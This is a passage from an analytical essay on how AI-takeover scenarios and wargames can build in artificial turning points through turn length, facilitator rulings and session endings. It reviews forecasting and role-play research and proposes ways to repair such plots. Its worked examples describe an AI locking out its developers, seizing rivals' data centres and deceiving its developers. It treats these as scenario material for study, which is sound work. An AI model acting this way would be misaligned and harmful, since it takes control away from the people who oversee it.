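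The name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s. In one of its exercises, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and on Iran's neighbours. Lawson notes that in the current war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

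Lawson accepts that planning is valuable and that political scientists are making wargames more systematic, but objects mainly to the companies' motives. Companies can use an exercise as sophisticated marketing, in this case to Congress, whose members they were hurrying to "educate".

The history is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of a cyber catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about attacks by AI systems, since the attacker in the 1996 exercise was a hostile state. A company with an interest in a scenario may also still be right about it. According to Lawson's summary, the companies expect the event within 6 to 12 months, so this prediction can be checked by October 2027.

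Even if the scenario came true, it would not be an AI takeover, because the public would still have the power to revolt and Congress could still punish companies. The exercises focus on a visible climax that comes before any point of no return, and may even help to prevent one. But they may also lead people to expect any serious loss of control to begin with a blackout.

### How the rules can create a turning point

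The length of a turn limits how gradual any change can look. For the one-month and four-year curves, the table gives the change in c(t), the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed, during a single turn centered on the 50% mark.

| Length of turn | Similar to | One-month rise | Four-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Robot Insurgency | 38% to 62% | 49.7% to 50.3% |
| Three months | Adler's session | Almost 0% to almost 100% | 47% to 53% |
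| Two years | Intelligence Rising | Almost 0% to almost 100% | 25% to 75% |

With two-year turns, the AI makes a large jump in one turn even on the slow curve, so players could easily experience the rise as a sudden break. Three-month turns distinguish the two curves much better, but six of them cover only 18 months. In that time the slow curve goes from about 30% to about 70%, so players would never see the beginning or the end of the process.

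A facilitator can also create a turning point by announcing one. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who met in Warsaw in September 2025 and played four rounds in three hours. In the game, campaigners organised a strike by vegan employees at a big AI company, and at first it worked. After the second round, the facilitator announced that American companies had developed AGI. This made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

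The strike illustrates how workers could lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this loss as happening job by job, but in the game it took one announcement between two rounds. A participant remarked that the usual methods of social movements had no time to work, which is true of almost any slow process in a three-hour game. Short exercises are therefore biased against gradual recovery as well as gradual decline.

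Sentient Futures ran the exercise three times, once in its original form and twice with animal welfare added, with early guidance from the AI Futures Project. All three runs ended with the United States and China heading for war. This agreement could reflect a real danger or the runs' shared design. Three runs with different rules, written by people who had never seen the original, would do more to distinguish these explanations than three more runs with the same rules.

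The choice of roles matters for the same reason. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests that a game with only two rival states may presuppose a conflict between them. The essay discusses The Endgame, a game for about 40 players, which dropped the European Union role because its players had little to do. The designers of Intelligence Rising similarly found that teams rarely affected the outcome unless they had advanced AI or power over those who did.

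Leaving out teams for employers, customers, voters and officials makes a better game, because these roles would be dull to play and no single decision they made would change the course of the game. But drift consists largely of millions of such decisions. An exercise with only a president, a chief executive and an AI will therefore tend to find that the future depends on those few actors.

The game designer plans a new version of The Endgame in which the AI would snowball in strength until it was "virtually unstoppable", because the designer thinks a contest between equals would be boring and a poor analogy for reality. Players would still have some way to win, since they find a game without one unsatisfying. These are reasonable choices for teaching people what a fast takeover might feel like, but the game would not be evidence that takeovers are sudden, because the sudden takeover is built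 into its rules.

Small tendencies in a facilitator's rulings also compound. Suppose an AI's plan needs five rulings in its favor. A facilitator who gives each step an 80% chance lets the plan succeed 33% of the time. One who thinks slightly better of the AI and gives each step 90% lets it succeed 59% of the time. Both facilitators would seem fair to the players, but over many sessions the first would report that humans usually win and the second that AIs usually do. If the facilitator also wrote a scenario in which the AI wins, all five rulings may repeat the judgment behind that scenario.

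The end of the session creates another artificial deadline. An AI with years ahead of it may do best to wait until success is almost certain, but its player gains nothing by waiting beyond the last round, and so may strike with only a 40% chance of success. A cluster of betrayals in the final half-hour is therefore poor evidence that real AI systems, or real governments, would act at a single moment. Organisers can weaken this effect by not telling players which round will be the last.

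Writing up a game can also introduce bias. After each game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator fills in a form on the key events of its early, middle, late and end stages, a format close to a four-act plot. A facilitator who knows that the game ended in war will naturally pick out the events that led to it and forget the dull turns in which war was avoided. Players also prefer to retell the sessions that had a good twist. RAND's reports avoid most of this bias by listing the questions and needs that came up across several runs, but they lose the order of events, which a reader would need to find a turning point.

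Facilitators could easily keep a better record by asking each player, at the end of every round, to write down the chance that an AI takeover attempt would succeed at that moment and the chance that humans could still regain control. These would be guesses, but players would make them before knowing the ending. If the estimated chance of a successful takeover rose gradually over six rounds before a dramatic finale, the finale would not be the turning point.

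## Tests of methods for correcting a scripted plot

An author who worries that a plot is scripted can imagine more futures, or let other people play the characters. Researchers have tested both methods, though mostly on politics and business disputes, where they could check the outcomes.

### Imagining more futures

Consultants who run scenario workshops claim that imagining several futures makes people less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts imagined ways Canada might break up and different futures for Japan's economy.

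For Canada, the experts first gave probabilities for the basic question, and these added up to 100%, as they should. They then judged many smaller scenarios, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, these probabilities added up to 158% on average, an example of the unpacking effect in experts.

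Open-minded experts were the most affected. Tetlock calls people "foxes" if they draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, and "hedgehogs" if they apply one big theory to everything. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise their totals averaged 209%. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst.

LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that more detail made the problem worse, and that imagining a change raised the probability people assigned to it more than imagining the status quo did. A sudden AI takeover and a gradual one are both changes, so an author who imagines ten kinds of takeover may come to think takeover more likely without learning which kind to expect.

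Workshops often end by asking people to scale their probabilities so they add up to 100%, but this doesn't restore the original judgment. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up. After picturing many routes, the expert assigns probabilities that total 70% for a break-up and 88% for survival. Scaling these to add up to 100% puts a break-up at 44%, more than double the original figure. In Tetlock's exercise, hedgehogs tended to go back to their first numbers, while foxes moved toward the new ones and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

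LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. Canada did not break up, so any method that raised the estimated probability of a break-up was bound to look inaccurate. The same exercise might have helped experts who did not expect a real upheaval that was about to happen.

### Forty-five minutes of training

Scenario methods did better in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014) randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Some people worked alone and others in teams. The first year's scores covered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

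The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%, the errors Tetlock had found. The probability course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows average scores in the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

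| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, probability training helped more than scenario training, which was better than no training. The gains were modest. On a question with two outcomes, going from 0.44 to 0.40 is like raising the probability assigned to the right answer from 53% to 55%.

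The difference between the courses may not be real. The research group, the Good Judgment Project, later re-analysed the first year with 384 forecasters who had each attempted more than 30 questions. This time, people with scenario training scored 11% better than untrained people, and those with probability training scored 10% better. The group then merged the courses, so its later results can't be used to compare them.

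Training did not help forecasters on a question decided by an unexpected event. The question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered the figure as weeks passed without a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Forecasters and scenario authors can both follow good rules and still look foolish on a single event.

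These results suggest that imagining futures helps if people also learn to keep their probabilities consistent and have their forecasts scored. AI scenario writers rarely get scores on the part that matters most, and they have no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate. But they can look for historical rates of other events in the plot, such as governments nationalising an industry in peacetime or companies overruling their own safety staff.

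### Role-play against unaided judgment

Role-play has produced much larger gains. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers and one between American football players and team owners. Some participants read about a conflict and predicted how it ended. Others acted out the roles of the people involved, and Green used their decision as the forecast. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, also made predictions.

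Five of the six conflicts involved interaction between the parties, and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong gives separate figures for these in an account published by Knowledge at Wharton. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts.

| Conflicts | Unaided judgment correct | Game theorists correct | Role-play correct |
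|---|---|---|---|
| Six (2002) | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| The five with interaction (2002) | 27% | 28% | 61% |
| Eight (2004) | 32% | 31% | 62% |

The first two rows imply that on the sixth conflict, roughly 80% of forecasts by both game theorists and role-players were right, compared with about a third of those made by unaided judgment. Role-play therefore beat unaided judgment on both kinds of conflict, but it beat the game theorists only where each side had to react to the other. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice ones and found that unaided experts did little better than novices, and neither did much better than guessing.

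Commentators on the 2002 trials asked whether older and more experienced players would do better, and whether playing a role improves a person's own forecasts. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's true advantage was probably larger than the trials showed. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that the critics' concerns did not weaken the case for role-play.

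The role-play results also call for caution because they cover only eight conflicts, which is a small sample however many people act them out. In the 2002 trials, role-play used about six people for each forecast, and unaided judgment used fewer than two. Mellers and colleagues found that teams forecast better than individuals, so some of the gain could come from having more people work on each forecast. Participants also chose from a list of possible decisions, as *Role Play Works* explains, whereas a scenario author has to think of the possibilities first.

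A good role-play forecast is also useless if nobody believes it. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival generators before a new market opened. Their behaviour in these roles was so unlike what they had expected that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

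The trials support using role-play to check the human decisions in a takeover plot. They give much less support for using it to check the AI's decisions, because the players and the people they imitated were all human.

### A grid of speeds and concentrations

Some AI scenario writers try to avoid a scripted plot by publishing several scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five, built around two questions: whether AI research speeds itself up or progress becomes gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings.

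To produce the grid, CFG first listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster. Nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, ruling out an arms race without automated research removes 128 combinations. The team then grouped the rest into about ten stories and asked 20 outside experts for comments.

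This process changed at least one scripted turning point. The team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two countries might instead act cautiously and remain hostile for a long time, so CFG wrote both endings. Criticism can therefore add alternatives to a scripted plot, but this example does not show which ending is more realistic.

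The grid is less useful for testing how suddenly humans lose control. One of the 25 factors was a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. CFG dropped it from the nine on the grounds that it mostly mattered by making misalignment more likely. The grid still varies the speed of AI progress, but it does not pair each story with one in which c(t), the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed, rises at a different speed.

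A large set of scenarios can still contain conspicuous turning points. In Plateau, a company called FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run in 2027, and everything in the two possible endings follows from the result. If the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. If it succeeds, the technology spreads and hackers use it to cause chaos.

CFG chose not to assign probabilities because it wanted policymakers to consider every scenario. This avoids false precision, but a reader may treat the ten endings as equally likely, or may raise the probability of all ten, as Tetlock's experts did. Without probabilities, no one can compare the stories with how likely their authors thought they were. The 20 experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the scenarios are not fully independent of *AI 2027*. No one has tested whether reading or writing such a grid improves forecasts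 about AI.

### Five plans in *AI 2040*

Another approach is to vary what people do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The year-by-year story follows Plan A, an international deal under which AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The report contrasts Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, which represent the other main ways the United States could respond.

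Comparing plans is a good way to find out whether a turning point depends on a human choice. If humans lose control under four plans and keep it under one, the choice of plan matters a great deal. If they lose control under all five, the decisive period probably came earlier. But the comparison works only if the author is willing to report a bad result for a favourite plan.

The team says it is recommending Plan A and predicting only the effects the plan would have. A critic therefore cannot count the 2029 deal as a mistaken forecast if it never happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the Americans in the story make only good choices, while everyone else follows their own incentives and sometimes tries to thwart them. This is deliberate, but it leaves the most important characters under the author's control.

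In the story, politicians accept the AI safety community's view of the race with China. A reader of the launch post objected that they were at least as likely to take over the AI companies. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable critique on LessWrong, describes the narrative as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. Its author expects the story to make the world more understandable and relatable than it will be. A turning point that people can understand and vote on may be one example.

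### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly to apply a method it had described in October 2025 in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The method tests a policy proposal by trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which the proposal makes the world better. A proposal that passes may still be bad, but if nobody can write such a story, the proposal has a serious problem.

The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. Writing the year after the race shows that "Beat China in the race" is not a full strategy, because the winner still has to deal with millions of AI systems and a frightened rival. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause may prevent some risky products, but it does nothing in a story where a company must choose between using a possibly misaligned AI and losing its lead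 within two months.

The method changed the team's own plot. In an early version of the new scenario, the United States and China paused AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The team then realised that neither country could verify the other's compliance, because much of the technology needed to do so did not exist. So they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. The agreement was the visible event, but it could succeed only because of this earlier work.

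This is one example, reported by the method's inventors, who also admit that writing a scenario can make its author overconfident and too attached to one future. Tetlock's totals of 158% and 209% suggest how large that effect could be, though his experts considered many branches, while a scenario author usually writes one.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader also objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows incentives may be wrong. The team replied that a plan that needs someone to act against their interests should at least include a reason why they would. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will comply. That objection applies to takeover plots, in which a president often orders a shutdown and the only open question is whether the AI will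 allow it.

An author could use the method to test a takeover story by trying to write a plausible version in which humans recover after the supposed point of no return. If that is easy, the point of no return is too early, but if recovery requires several strokes of luck, the date has passed a reasonable test.

### Repairing a sharp story

Suppose an author writes a plot in which an AI system that runs a company's computer security locks out its developers in October 2029. Within a week it controls rivals' data centres too, and no one can dislodge it afterwards. The author wants to know how much of this sharp break reflects what they believe could happen and how much they added to make the story work.

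The author can start by replacing the date with a distribution. These invented figures show the probability the author assigns to a successful takeover in each period.

| Period | Chance of takeover in this period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 5% |
| 2029 | 15% | 20% |
| 2030 | 12% | 32% |
| 2031 | 8% | 40% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 15% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The story is set in 2029, the most likely year for a takeover, but the author thinks there is only a 20% chance of one by the end of that year, and just over a 1% chance in October itself. If 2029 ends without a takeover, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.08, whereas a reader who treated the story as certain would get 2.

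Long-range forecasts of this kind can be checked, but it takes a long time. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions from 1988 and 1997 about whether national borders and countries' nuclear status would change. They could not be fully resolved until 2022. The study covers slow-moving subjects with known causes, so accurate forecasts there would not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI.

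Uncertainty about the date is easily mistaken for gradual change. Suppose the author is sure that c(t) will rise within a single month, but thinks that month could equally well be any of the next 60. The average of these futures climbs from 10% after six months to 90% after 54 months, a four-year rise, even though the rise takes only one month in each future. Publishing only the average would hide a real threshold. The author therefore needs to give both the distribution of dates and a separate estimate of how long the rise would take once it began.

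Writing a version in which the attack fails helps with that estimate. The author moves the attack back to April 2029 and changes as little else as possible. In April, engineers at a rival company still run their own backups, and they notice the intrusion and cut the connection within an hour. The author judges that the attack would have a 10% chance of success in April, compared with 80% in October.

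On the logistic curve, the steepness is the change in the logarithm of the odds divided by the time:

k = (ln 4 + ln 9) / 6 ≈ 0.60 per month

The climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k, or a little over seven months. The author believes in a fairly fast rise, but the week in October covers only the attack. An honest revision would show rivals handing over their backups during the summer. The failed version should also give the AI a fair chance to resist.

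Finally, the author can draw rare events at random. Before revising the plot, the author lists six events that could disrupt it: a war over Taiwan, a financial crash, a huge cyberattack, a fire at the main data centre, the sudden loss of a company's chief executive, and the discovery that an AI has been deceiving its developers. Suppose each has a 1% chance in any month, independently of the others. Over 24 months, the chance of at least one is

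1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 76%

The author runs a random number generator for each event in each month and has to use the result. One draw might produce a crash in month 9, which cuts spending on AI and delays the attack by a year. Another might produce a cyberattack in month 20 that pushes rivals to buy the security system sooner, so that the takeover comes early. If the takeover still happens in most draws but its date varies, the author has good reason to keep it in the scenario without assigning it a specific month.

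The probabilities and the list of events are still the author's guesses, and an event missing from the list can never be drawn. The author should also publish every draw, because drawing ten times and keeping only the most exciting result reintroduces the bias.

### Repairing a drift story

Suppose another author writes about a government that gradually hands its welfare system to AI. The decisions get faster and cheaper, officials understand them less and less, and by 2040 "nobody is really in charge". The author never says when this became irreversible.

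To fix this, the author lists the steps in order and estimates the chance, after each one, that a serious effort would restore human control. These figures are also invented.

| Year | Step | Chance of recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI drafts the decisions and officials approve them | 95% |
| 2030 | Agencies stop training new caseworkers | 80% |
| 2033 | The last experienced caseworkers retire | 45% |
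| 2035 | Courts and auditors depend on the same AI | 15% |

If the author counts recovery as possible while its chance is above 50%, the end of training in 2030 is the last step from which humans could still reverse course. They lose that ability around 2033, when the people who remember how to do the work leave. A reader can now argue with the author, for instance by pointing out that a government could rehire retired staff.

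The story also needs an observation that would show the threshold had passed, such as the result of a yearly drill. One region switches the AI off for a month, and its staff process claims by hand. The region fails if they process fewer than half of the claims on time. Falling costs and satisfied claimants would not show that the threshold had passed, because they could occur on either side of it.

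Suppose a region would fail 90% of the time if the threshold had been crossed, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance it had been crossed should be 82% sure after one region fails and 95% sure after two fail, provided that the regions don't share some unrelated problem, such as a strike. In the story, a minister could read the reports of both failures and attribute them to the weather.

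This repair can introduce the opposite error. The chance of recovery falls from 80% to 15% over five years, so treating one caseworker's retirement party as the moment humanity lost the welfare system would be misleading. The author should give the range, 2030 to 2035, and the best single guess. If the chance had dropped from 80% to 15% in one step, the original story would have left out a real threshold, and the author should then write a scene for that step.

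### The missing trial

No controlled trial appears to have tested any of these five methods on AI scenarios. Date distributions have the best support from outside AI scenarios, since forecasting tournaments have scored probabilities for years. *AI 2027* includes a version in which the AI fails, and some tabletop exercises use dice, but neither was set up to measure whether these features made anyone's beliefs more accurate. There is even less evidence for naming the last reversible step and for naming an observation that would reveal it.

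Researchers could test a repair before any takeover happens. They could ask authors to record privately how c(t), the chance of recovery, changes over time, and then to write a story. They would randomly choose which authors repaired their stories, and ask readers to estimate the same curve from the text alone. A repair works if it brings the readers' curve closer to the author's. The trial would need both sharp and gradual stories, because a repair that made every reader expect slower change would look like a success on the sharp ones.
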